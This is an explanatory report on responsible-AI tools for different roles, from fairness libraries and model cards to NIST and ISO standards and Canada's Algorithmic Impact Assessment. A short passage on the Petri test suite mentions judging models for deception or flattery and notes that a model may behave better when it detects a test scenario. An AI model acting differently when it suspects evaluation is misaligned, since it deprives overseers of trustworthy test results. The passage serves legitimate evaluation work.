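The data scientist's results can help other people only if she writes them down. A model card for the hiring screen would list the selection rates for men and women alongside the uses she intended. A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A datasheet could reveal, for example, that all the training data came from one company's hiring decisions over ten years, which the selection rates would not show.

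These documents rely mostly on the developer's own knowledge and can be no better than that knowledge. They also describe only one component of the hiring process an applicant goes through. Suppose the card reports the selection rates when the screen shortlists the top half of applicants. An employer with 500 applicants and time for 20 interviews will set a much higher cut-off, where the ratio between women's and men's selection rates could be very different. The card would be accurate but of little use for assessing that employer's shortlist.

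Model cards are intended for policymakers, advocates and users as well as developers. Wong and colleagues quote Google's hope that the cards will "help advocacy groups better understand the impact of AI on their communities". The evidence that they do is weak. The interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* suggested that people outside technical work find the standard format difficult. *What's documented in AI?*, a large analysis of published cards, found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. An advocate would probably want to read the limitations and evaluation first. Neither study was designed to test whether advocates or policymakers could achieve anything with a card, so a well-written one might still help them.

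Google describes these readers as receiving information. Wong and colleagues find this role for outsiders in many toolkits, where they may tell the development team about possible harms or hear about them from the team, but have no power to shape the design.

Newer documentation relies less on the developer's memory. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build responsible AI into working systems. Several propose records that software creates automatically. One method computes a digital fingerprint for each of the training data, the code that prepared it, the settings and the finished model, then combines these into a single fingerprint and stores it where nobody can edit it without being noticed. If someone later changes any of the files, the fingerprints no longer match.

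Fingerprinting would let an auditor confirm that the hiring screen in use is the one the company approved. It would not reveal whether the company should have approved it, because biased data can be fingerprinted too. Other studies in the review describe storing a model's history as linked records that people can search with a query language. These records may well be more complete than a model card, but a tenants' group or a city councillor is even less likely to be able to read them.

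### Checklists and workshop cards

Some of the most important questions about a hiring screen have no numerical answer, such as whether the people in the training data agreed to this use of their data, and whether the company can switch the screen off if something goes wrong. Deon's checklist includes questions like these. The software adds the checklist to the project's folder, with sections on data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. The team ticks off the items as it works through them, and the file stays with the code, where colleagues can see it.

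Deon can't check whether a team deserves a tick. For one item, the team confirms that it has tested the model's results for fairness across different groups. The team with the ratio of 0.60 can truthfully tick this item because it ran the test.

Workshop cards are for discussion and require no programming. Judgment Call is a card game from Microsoft for product teams. Each player receives a stakeholder, a star rating and an ethical principle, and writes a review of the product from that stakeholder's perspective. For the hiring screen, a player might have to write a one-star review about fairness from a rejected applicant, such as a father whose three years at home with his children counted against him. The players then discuss the reviews and end up with a list of concerns they might not have thought of in an ordinary meeting.

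The weakness is that the father is fictional, so the players can only write what they can imagine. A team with no experience of, say, applying for jobs with a criminal record may never think of it. Fairlearn's makers likewise warn that without a process for engaging stakeholders, practitioners may fall back on their personal experiences and identities and overlook harms. Other Microsoft exercises, Community Jury and Harms Modeling, call for input from people outside the team.

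One of the principles in IDEO's AI Ethics Cards is that AI should "extend and enhance our capabilities, not replace them". A team that took this seriously might decide that software should help recruiters read applications but should not reject anyone itself. The cards have an advantage here over a fairness library, because a team can't use the library until it has a model, or at least a dataset. Fairlearn's documentation describes the "solutionism trap", the mistake of assuming that the best answer to a problem must involve technology, but none of the library's functions can detect this mistake.

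The wording of such exercises affects the answers. Wong and colleagues distinguish toolkits framed around harm to people from those framed around risk to the organisation. If the question on a card is who the hiring screen could harm, the obvious answer is a qualified woman who doesn't get an interview. If the question is about risk, users may answer with a lawsuit or a bad newspaper story and leave out a harm that nobody is likely to sue over or write about. Few toolkits help users think about this difference. Wong and colleagues found that almost none of the 27 explicitly discusses ethical theory; Design Ethically, which gives a short overview of "duty-based" and "results-based" ethics, is an exception.

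They also criticise the toolkits for treating ethics largely as self-reflection or team discussion, without explaining how either would change what the organisation does. This criticism is fair of a card game, but a team has to notice a problem before it can act on it, and the cards at least let a recruiter or a lawyer help with that. There is little evidence about whether problems raised in these workshops lead to different products. The trial of the Value-Harm Cards, for instance, collected designers' ratings, which don't show what a team would later build.

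### Test suites for language models and agents

Most of these tools were built when hiring screens produced scores. A newer screen may be a language model that reads applications and writes a paragraph about each person, or an agent, which is a language model that takes actions such as searching for candidates and emailing them. Selection rates can still be used to check the final shortlist, but they don't show whether the paragraphs describe men as "ambitious" and women as "helpful".

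A test suite for a language model starts with a collection of prompts or scenarios. The developer connects the suite to the model and runs it, and a fixed rule, a person or a second language model grades each response. The developer gets a set of scores, usually with the conversations that were graded. TrustEval, from the OECD's catalogue, is a suite of this kind.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, goes further towards testing agents. The user describes a situation in ordinary English. An "auditor" model then simulates the users and software tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. In its first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. For the hiring agent, someone could describe a manager who hints that he prefers younger candidates, and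 see whether the agent favours them.

The results depend on which situations people thought to write down and on whether the judge model detects politely phrased age discrimination. The model under test may also behave better if it detects that the manager isn't real.

Testing before release also can't show how a system will behave a year later. The studies reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues are mainly about the period after release. A common technique is to watch for drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model less accurate without any visible fault. If a company starts advertising jobs in a new region, for example, the applicants may no longer resemble those the screen learned from. One phishing-detection system in the review flagged drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but often not why, and engineers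 who receive too many unexplained alarms start to ignore them.

Teams can also write rules as code, so that software checks each updated model before it goes into use and blocks it if it breaks a rule. This is much stronger than a checklist, which a busy team can tick and forget, but it also gives a poor rule more force. A team could easily require a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80, and the software would then approve the screen that chose women at random.

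### Have the newer tools widened the audience?

The audience for these newer tools seems to have become wider for writing tests but narrower for running them. Writing a scenario in English requires no programming, so a recruiter or an employment lawyer could contribute to a test suite but not to Fairlearn. An engineer will usually still have to install the software, pay for access to the models and make sense of the scores. Monitoring tools have an even narrower audience, because they are part of the software that engineers use to run a system. The output may have more varied readers than before. Nirujan and colleagues link the growth of automatic records to laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which require companies to show evidence of their controls, so auditors and regulators have a reason to want the results.

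Nirujan and colleagues found that accountability and auditability were the most common concerns in the 44 studies, while human oversight received much less attention. Many studies state that a person should review the system's decisions, but fewer specify who is responsible for the review or how it would fit into the work.

The review also suggests that technical tools have spread beyond the modelling stage, where Kuehnert and colleagues found most of them. Its chart of studies by stage has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, compared with one for labelling data. Much of this difference comes from the search terms, which included "model deployment" and "drift detection". Only two of the 44 titles mention language models or agents, so the review is better evidence about AI systems in general than about the newest ones.

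### How practitioners use these tools

Early research on practitioners concentrated on fairness libraries. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021) used surveys and interviews to examine six open-source libraries, and Wesley Deng and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners tried to use such toolkits in their work. Richardson and colleagues gave practitioners simulated problems and observed them using the tools. Wong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 77 AI ethics toolkits by Crockett and colleagues, who found that many lacked instructions or training to help people adopt them.

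AI Fairness 360's makers learned how hard their toolkit was to use when they built an online demonstration for business users who couldn't program. In early versions, visitors chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one metric from a list of up to five. This overwhelmed even people who knew about AI, because they weren't yet equipped to make those choices. The makers reduced the first step to a choice between three datasets, displayed the results for all five metrics at once, and coloured the charts to show which values counted as fair.

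The result is easier to understand, but it makes some of the hardest decisions for the visitor. As first released, it also worked only with the three built-in datasets, so a personnel manager could learn from it what a bias report looks like but couldn't test her own company's hiring screen. There was less evidence that the toolkit was easy for programmers. Bellamy and colleagues report that a researcher contributed code within days and found the toolkit "very easy to follow", but they concede that they can't generalise from one user, who was also a fairness researcher.

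The review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that more practitioners have since begun to use the fairness libraries. This is encouraging, but greater use can include people who compute a ratio of 0.90 and stop there.

Most makers don't report testing their tools' usability or effect, and Kuehnert and colleagues worry that people will misuse untested tools and gain a false sense of assurance. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar weakness in the newer engineering work, which has far more prototypes and controlled experiments than studies of long-term use in real systems.

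A better study would follow several companies that use hiring screens, some with one of these tools and some without. It would record what the staff found, what they changed and who got interviews afterwards. The study would be slow and expensive, and companies would have to show researchers results that might be used against them in court.

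## Tools for managers and executives, and for dividing work among roles

Suppose a data scientist finds that a hiring screen shortlists women at 0.60 times the rate for men. The data scientist can change the model. The head of human resources, who is paying for the project, can approve the screen, fund more work on it, limit its use or stop it. She has little use for the code that computed the ratio. A tool for her has to cover what could go wrong, what duties the company has, and who will address the problem.

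One common result is a risk register, a list of possible problems that managers keep and update. An entry for the hiring screen could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The screen rejects qualified women more often than qualified men |
| Likelihood | High, because it happened in the last test |
| Severity | High for applicants, medium for the company |
| Action | Retrain the model and repeat the test |
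| Owner | Product manager |
| Deadline | Before recruiters start using the screen |

A leader may also produce a sign-off, which records that a named person has approved the project, often with conditions. Another possible output is a list of who will do which tasks. All of these depend on other people's measurements, and an executive usually can't tell whether the data scientist tested the right thing. But withholding a sign-off can prevent a release, which a fairness library can't do.

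Few tools are written for leaders, as Kuehnert and colleagues found, although many produce reports for them.

### Frameworks and standards for leaders

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Three of its four parts, Map, Measure and Manage, are mostly about finding, testing and treating the risks of particular AI systems. The other part, Govern, is about the organisation, so much of it falls to leaders. It has six groups of outcomes, which in plain words are these:

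- **Policies:** The organisation knows the relevant law, decides how much risk it will tolerate, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and plans how to review and retire them.
- **Accountability:** Staff have clear, written roles and suitable training, and executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
- **People:** A diverse team informs decisions, and policies define who oversees each system.
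- **Culture:** Teams think critically about safety, write down possible harms, and share information about incidents.
- **Outside views:** The organisation collects feedback from people outside the team that built the system, and uses it.
- **Suppliers:** The organisation manages the risks of other companies' software and data, and has a plan in case they fail.

The group on accountability may be the most demanding for an executive, because she can't leave the decision about the hiring screen to the data science team. NIST wants much of this in writing, but the framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company can claim to follow Govern without showing its documents to an outsider. NIST also leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation, so a company has to decide whether it can tolerate a ratio of 0.60.

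ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has firmer requirements. They apply to an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to control part of its work. Top management must set an AI policy and objectives, provide staff and money, assign responsibilities, and review the system at planned intervals. The organisation must also assess its risks, choose controls, justify omitting any control listed in the standard's annex, carry out internal audits, and correct the faults it finds.

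A company can pay an independent certification body to check this. The auditors will ask for records such as risk assessments, the results of management reviews, and evidence that somebody corrected a fault. A certificate is therefore better proof than a company's own statement that it follows NIST's framework. However, it covers the management system, not a product. A certified company could still have a screen with a ratio of 0.60 if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its procedures.

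ISO/IEC 38507 is a 28-page guide for boards on governing an organisation's use of AI. The board remains accountable for what the organisation does with AI and can't shift that responsibility to the software. The guide contains advice rather than requirements, so a board doesn't have to prove that it follows the guide.

*RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the subjects ISO/IEC 38507 covers. Standards experts linked the paper's 22 guidelines for responsible AI to eight ISO standards. They linked 15 to ISO/IEC 38507, including those on obtaining approval for a system's intended uses, encouraging people to report harms, and retiring a system safely. A director could use these guidelines to ask at the next board meeting who approved the company's hiring screen and for which jobs, how a recruiter would report a problem with it, and what will happen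 to the applicants' data when the company replaces it.

The full texts of these standards are also behind a paywall, so Constantinides and colleagues could print only short, simplified summaries. The price is negligible for a large company, but it might matter to a rejected applicant who wants to know what a certificate means.

### Harm to people or risk to the company

Wong and colleagues found that toolkits tend to present ethics to executives and boards as a business risk, and also as a way to stand out from competitors. Some toolkits offer to generate compliance reports. The risk framing also appears in government, where San Francisco's Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit describes itself as "a risk management framework for governments (and other people too!)". In the integrate.ai guide, the job of executives is to "set the right incentives and arbitrate stalemates".

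The practical argument for the business-risk framing is that most large companies already have people who manage legal and financial risk, with budgets and some authority to delay a product. If they enter the unfair hiring screen in their risk register, it gets an owner and a deadline, whereas nobody may be responsible for responding to a general concern about fairness. Wong and colleagues accept that the language of business risk can be tactically useful because it can give ethics work access to processes and resources it might not otherwise have. They make a similar point about the language of human rights, which can help a toolkit fit into the human rights assessments that some companies already carry out.

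They object that the company's interests can then replace those of the people it harms. Suppose the company's lawyers think there is a 2% chance each year that rejected women will win a claim costing $1 million. The expected cost is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000. If correcting the screen costs $60,000, leaving it alone will look better in a register that counts only the company's losses.

The women's losses could be the same whether the chance of a successful claim is 2% or 10%. But at 10%, the expected cost is $100,000, and the correction becomes worth paying for. The applicants' protection therefore depends on how likely they are to sue, and people who never learn why a company rejected them are unlikely to.

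Wong and colleagues go further and argue that the language of risk lets companies avoid asking whether their business model causes the harm. They cite Metcalf and Moss, who describe a belief in Silicon Valley that ethical solutions must be limited to what is profitable. For a hiring screen, the profitable solution might be a fairer model, when it would be better to have recruiters read the applications.

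An example that Wong and colleagues take from Silbey's work on industrial safety can support both sides. Organisations often ignore slow oil leaks because the leaks don't take a form that the organisation can recognise. As defenders argue, a risk register can make a slow harm visible to managers. But a register of the company's losses would leave out a harm that causes the company no loss.

A company can reduce this problem by recording the two kinds of harm separately, as in the register entry for the hiring screen. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires organizations to assess a system's consequences for individuals, groups and society as well as its risks. Separate records at least show the executive the harm to applicants, though she may still decide that $60,000 is too much. A study of toolkits' wording can't show how often the framing brings in money or leads a company to overlook people.

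### A responsibility assignment matrix

A register entry usually has one owner, but correcting a hiring screen takes several people. A responsibility assignment matrix is a table that states who does each task, who answers for it, who gives advice and who has to be told. Project managers in many fields use them. Here is a small one for a company that is building its own hiring screen:

| Task | Head of human resources | Product manager | Data scientist | Employment lawyer | Recruiters | Applicants' representative |
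|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to build a screen | Answers | Does | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Choose the training data | Told | Answers | Does | Consulted | Consulted | Told |
| Compare results for men and women | Told | Answers | Does | Consulted | Told | Told |
| Approve the screen for use | Does and answers | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Told | Told |
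| Deal with applicants' complaints | Told | Answers | Consulted | Consulted | Does | Consulted |
| Switch the screen off after a fault | Answers | Consulted | Does | Told | Told | Told |

Each row should have exactly one person who answers for the task. If two people do, each might assume the other is dealing with it.

Under the matrix, the data scientist computes the ratio of 0.60, the product manager is accountable for the test, and the head of human resources must be told the result before she approves the screen. Without the row for approval, the data scientist could do her job perfectly and the head of human resources might still never see the result.

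Reading down a column shows one role's part in all the tasks. The data scientist carries out many tasks but is accountable for none of them, which seems right if she can't delay the launch. The applicants' representative is at most consulted. The company could give the representative a vote on approval, but it would have to add a label for that, since the usual four don't include one.

A responsibility matrix can also be wrong about the organisation, because naming someone as answerable for a task doesn't give her the money or authority to act.

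Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use a matrix for a different purpose: to help an outside assessor record how involved each group was at each stage, and so decide whom to question about what. Its rows are for leaders, designers, developers, deployers (the people who test and install the system), end-users and affected communities. The cells are blank because the right entries depend on the system, although the researchers expect some to be similar across systems, such as developers' heavy involvement in statistical modelling. Leaving the cells blank is sensible, but a company that hopes to copy a finished matrix will have to do the difficult work of filling it in.

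### Who owns AI governance in companies

Kuehnert and colleagues write that organisations often define and assign responsibilities for AI ambiguously, which leads to confusion and inefficiency. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 28% of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board did. On average, respondents named two leaders. Joint ownership can work if the leaders divide the tasks, but the figures don't show whether these leaders had.

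In a more recent study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 17 people. Eleven had worked on or used one of two AI systems, and six were experts in assurance, auditing or governance. The interviewees described governance as internal and improvised for each use. In some organisations, individual team leaders set the standards. One leader said there was no central team to dictate how staff should document their systems. Other organisations had company-wide standards but kept them private.

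Even a clear assignment of responsibilities can be out of date within months. Four of the 11 people who had worked on or used the systems held more than one role, and three of those four were designers, developers and deployers at once. One project had gone through three versions of its team. If the product manager in the hiring-screen matrix leaves, someone has to take over her rows.

### Guidelines for each role

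A matrix shows who does each task but not how to do it. Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia wrote 22 guidelines intended for both technical and non-technical staff. They drafted the list from 17 research papers, then revised it through interviews with AI researchers and developers and panels with standards experts. Each guideline is a short instruction with an example. They assigned the guidelines to three roles: designers, engineers or researchers, and managers or executives. The last group includes ethics advisers and ethics board members.

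Engineers and researchers still get the most guidelines, with 21, compared with 16 for designers and 12 for managers. Ten guidelines, such as identifying possible harms and reporting results for different groups, apply to everyone. Five apply only to engineers and researchers, and managers have none of their own.

Some of the assignments are odd. Giving people incentives to report harms is assigned to designers and engineers but not to managers, who usually control the incentives. Developing strategies to reduce harms is assigned to designers and managers, although the example includes sampling techniques and defences during training, which are engineers' work. A company would benefit from checking the assignments against its own staff's roles before adopting them.

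The team put the guidelines into a web tool. The user chooses a role and a phase of the project, then sees the relevant guidelines one at a time as cards. For each card, the user answers whether the project has already followed the guideline and, if not, whether it should do so later. The answers sort the cards into three piles, for guidelines the project has followed, should consider, or can ignore as inapplicable. The user can download the answers as a report for colleagues or senior leaders. This is quick, but a manager who finds a guideline inconvenient can answer "no" twice to send the card to the inapplicable pile.

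In late 2022, 14 people at one large technology company tried the tool: five researchers, three engineers, three designers and three managers. They used it for up to 20 minutes while thinking about their own AI projects, and spent the same time with a web page containing Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. They then rated both on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The tool averaged 66 and the checklist 44. Twelve participants found the tool's guidelines valuable for learning about responsible AI, and ten thought the guidelines suited their roles.

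The trial can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of their presentation, because one set came as interactive cards and the other as a plain list. A score of 66 is also close to the average of about 68 for products tested on this scale. Participants still considered the checklist relevant for audits and certification.

A bigger problem is that no participant was clearly non-technical. All 14 had significant expertise in AI, and 13 had doctorates. The three managers specialised in machine learning or computer vision, so the study doesn't show that a head of human resources with no technical training could use the guidelines. One manager did realise that he would need an expert for some of the assessments, which is useful for a manager to learn. Others wanted help with coordination, such as seeing how colleagues had answered, which the tool didn't offer.

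Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, describe software that would let people in each role interact with a system through their own AI agent. They connected a bank's loan-decision model to separate agents for a business manager, a data scientist, an auditor, an ethics lead and a customer, who each type questions or instructions in ordinary language. The manager, for example, can change a business target, which the software translates into new settings for the model. The ethics lead can look for bias linked to postal codes, and the customer can contest a decision.

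This could save the manager from relying on a data scientist to interpret every result. It could also let her change who gets a loan without understanding what she has changed. The researchers ran five scripted scenarios in a bank's test environment and judged them by watching the software and reading its logs. They report that it met all six of their objectives for every role. That shows the software could carry out the script, but real managers and customers might ask for things the script didn't include.

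### Third-party assurance

A company that divides the work well among roles is still assessing its own work. Kim and colleagues propose an assurance process that brings in an assessor from outside the team. They borrow the term "assurance" from accounting and use it to mean an examination of both a system's results and how people produced them, preferably repeated during development. They consider an audit narrower, usually later, and more concerned with finding fault.

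The assessor identifies and interviews the people in each role, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a table of good practices to grade each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The description of the next grade up serves as a recommendation for improvement. The report also gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

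The researchers tried it on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's already abandoned tool for tagging business documents, and four employees took part. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and seven people took part, including three end-users.

The interviews produced findings that a test of the model would have missed. A leader said the company had built the document tagger because of the business's "aggressiveness" in wanting to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the staff meant to use it, and a designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for". An assessment before development began might have stopped the project much more cheaply.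 In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the tool affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

These are good reasons to examine leaders' decisions as well as the model. But the pilots tested only part of the process. The researchers didn't collect the data, performance results or documents, so they didn't assess the systems' outcomes. They also carried out the assessments themselves, so the pilots can't show whether another assessor would reach the same conclusions. Nobody from an affected community took part, and one end-user thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all.

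The six outside experts worked in financial services, at a car company and at a nonprofit. They generally thought the process was comprehensive and that experienced professionals could learn it easily, but they were responding to a ten-minute presentation and had not used the process. Three warned that assessors could make mistakes, which might be severe for a high-risk system.

Companies may refuse to take part. A lawyer at the car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better. The researchers accept that companies lack incentives to agree, and suggest that regularly publishing the reports might create some by putting pressure on companies' reputations. This is the business-risk argument again, here used to persuade companies to let in an outside assessor. NIST and PwC, an accounting firm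 that sells assurance services, helped fund the research. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a trial by people with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

### The White House accord

Six of the largest AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) was less impressed, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

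The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has committed to the following:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
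- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

This divides the work among staff, outsiders and directors, and it is more specific than NIST's framework about when leaders must act. But as of December 6, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline. The board review is only an aim, and none of the dated commitments covers publishing the auditors' findings.

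The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, and an auditor needs something to compare a company's practice with. Hiring early could be useful if the auditors spend January questioning the draft standards, but less useful if each company writes standards it already meets and then pays an auditor to confirm this.

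The accord's controls address a different kind of problem from the hiring screen's. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that gives one purpose as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a company had met this commitment without checking whether its model treats job applicants fairly. An employer that builds a hiring screen on the model would still have to check that itself.

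## Tools for policymakers and for customers who buy AI

A government can set conditions for every department under it, and an organisation that buys AI can refuse to pay. Most officials and buyers haven't built the AI systems themselves, so their tools are mainly questions, scores and contract terms.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is one of the older tools for officials and has a long public record. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal policy, requires departments to complete this questionnaire before they use software to make or support certain decisions about people, such as whether a visitor gets a visa. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and has applied it to all new systems since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees administration across the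 federal government, maintains the questionnaire.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that summarises staff emails would normally fall outside it.

The assessment is written for the department's own project team. The Secretariat recommends a team with varied expertise and expects it to consult privacy officials, lawyers and diversity specialists. The assistant deputy minister, a senior official, is responsible for the assessment. The public can read the result but does not help fill in the form.

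### From answers to a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. Sixty-five questions measure risk, and 41 measure what the department has done about it:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: the project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: the system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: the algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: the decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
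| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Data can add slightly more points than the system's impact on people and the environment.

On a completed form, the points appear beside each answer, as in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used in employment insurance. The model is meant to find claims that recalculation would not change, so that officers can work on the others first. The department answered that it expected the model to be very effective, and that answer added no points to the model's risk score.

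The impact level depends on the total as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75%, and Level IV (very high) to 100%. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the department deducts 15% from the risk score before working out the level.

Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has 90 out of a possible 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score is reduced by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it stays in Level III. This gives a department a good reason to add one more safeguard, but also a reason to describe its existing safeguards generously.

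The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. If the team doesn't know an answer, the Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. For a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For a risk question it makes the system look safer when the team knows less about it. A project with 47 risk points is at 28%, in Level II. If the team doesn't know the answers that account for five of those points, the score drops to 42, or just under 25%, which puts the project in Level I.

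### From the score to the safeguards

Each level has its own requirements. These are some of the main ones in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
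| Explanation | A general one, published | One for each person refused a benefit or service | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top civil servant | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, so the details may have changed. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias before launch and telling people how to challenge a decision.

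For the benefits system with 90 risk points, a single mitigation point could therefore determine whether a person must make the final decision on each claim. Few of the tools in earlier sections have consequences like this.

Peer review is the main check on a department's answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to start by comparing the answers with the department's documents and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers need about five years' relevant experience or a suitable mix of education and experience. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

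However, the department chooses the reviewers and can pay them. The guide includes precautions, such as declaring conflicts of interest and being wary of two departments reviewing each other's systems. The department can publish a summary instead of the full review, and it can reject recommendations if it gives reasons. Level I projects need no review at all, which is a bigger gap. If a team reaches Level I because it didn't know the answers, the people most likely to notice never review its project.

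### How many departments have published one

Assessments were published slowly at first. An early report by Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, mentions only one submitted assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later reported 18 published assessments. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and nearly half came from the immigration department.

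That looks low for a government with more than 200 departments and agencies, but nobody has published a reliable count of the systems that need an assessment. The closest substitute is a register of federal AI systems, which the government released in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed its 409 entries from 42 organisations. Dividing 22 by 409 would give a poor estimate of how many systems that need an assessment have one, because departments use 86% of the listed systems internally, many for tasks such as searching documents, and 44% are still in development. The government also compiled the register partly from published assessments, so it is a poor way to find the missing ones.

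The Secretariat seems to have been worried about compliance. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists increasing and verifying compliance as one goal, and proposes that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that officials approve each assessment as well as complete and publish it. The Secretariat's current guidance requires approval when departments update published assessments.

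### What reviewers found in the visa system

The immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary visas by complexity. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, and only officers can refuse applications. The department's assessment put the system in Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none, partly because the software makes only positive decisions.

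Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied this assessment and the peer review by the National Research Council, a government research agency, in *Is This Not Enough?*. The reviewers liked the model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a series of simple tests people can follow. They also found the documentation clear and thought it sensible to retrain the model every three months. They recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Having this disagreement on the public record is useful because it shows what the department gave up and why.

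The reviewers concentrated on the model and said much less about how officers make decisions. The assessment mentions bias tests, change logs and a process for recording staff overrides, but often notes that the documents aren't public. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation. Readers can learn that the software sorts applications into tiers, but they won't find a detailed explanation of what determines an application's tier. The June 2025 changes gave departments more space to explain impacts and safeguards, which may help with later assessments.

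The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. About 5% of these were about temporary visas. In one post, the writer's friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and declared C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter listed insufficient finances as one reason, and the writer wanted to know how much would have been enough. An Afghan man living in Kuwait asked whether to apply with his family or alone, and what bank balance to show. Others compared waiting times, because the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390.

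A published assessment of the triage software can't answer these questions. It also includes little about the harm caused by waiting, which could be serious for someone who has a job offer or wants her parents with her when she gives birth. The posts are weaker evidence about the software, because people are more likely to write on Reddit when something has gone wrong, few of the posts mentioned an algorithm, and officers made the refusals. But they do show that a department can meet its disclosure duties and still leave applicants guessing how it decides.

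### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology assesses a whole country. UNESCO published it in 2023 to help governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states had adopted in 2021. The questions are in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. They include whether the country has a data protection law and how many people can get online.

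A national team and experts working with UNESCO gather answers for the assessment and write a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have started or finished an assessment. A minister might learn from the report that no public body has the staff to inspect AI systems, which a department filling in Canada's questionnaire would not find out. But the report won't show whether a particular visa system is fair. The assessment also has no equivalent of Canada's impact levels, so a government can accept the report without acting on it.

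### How an organisation buys AI

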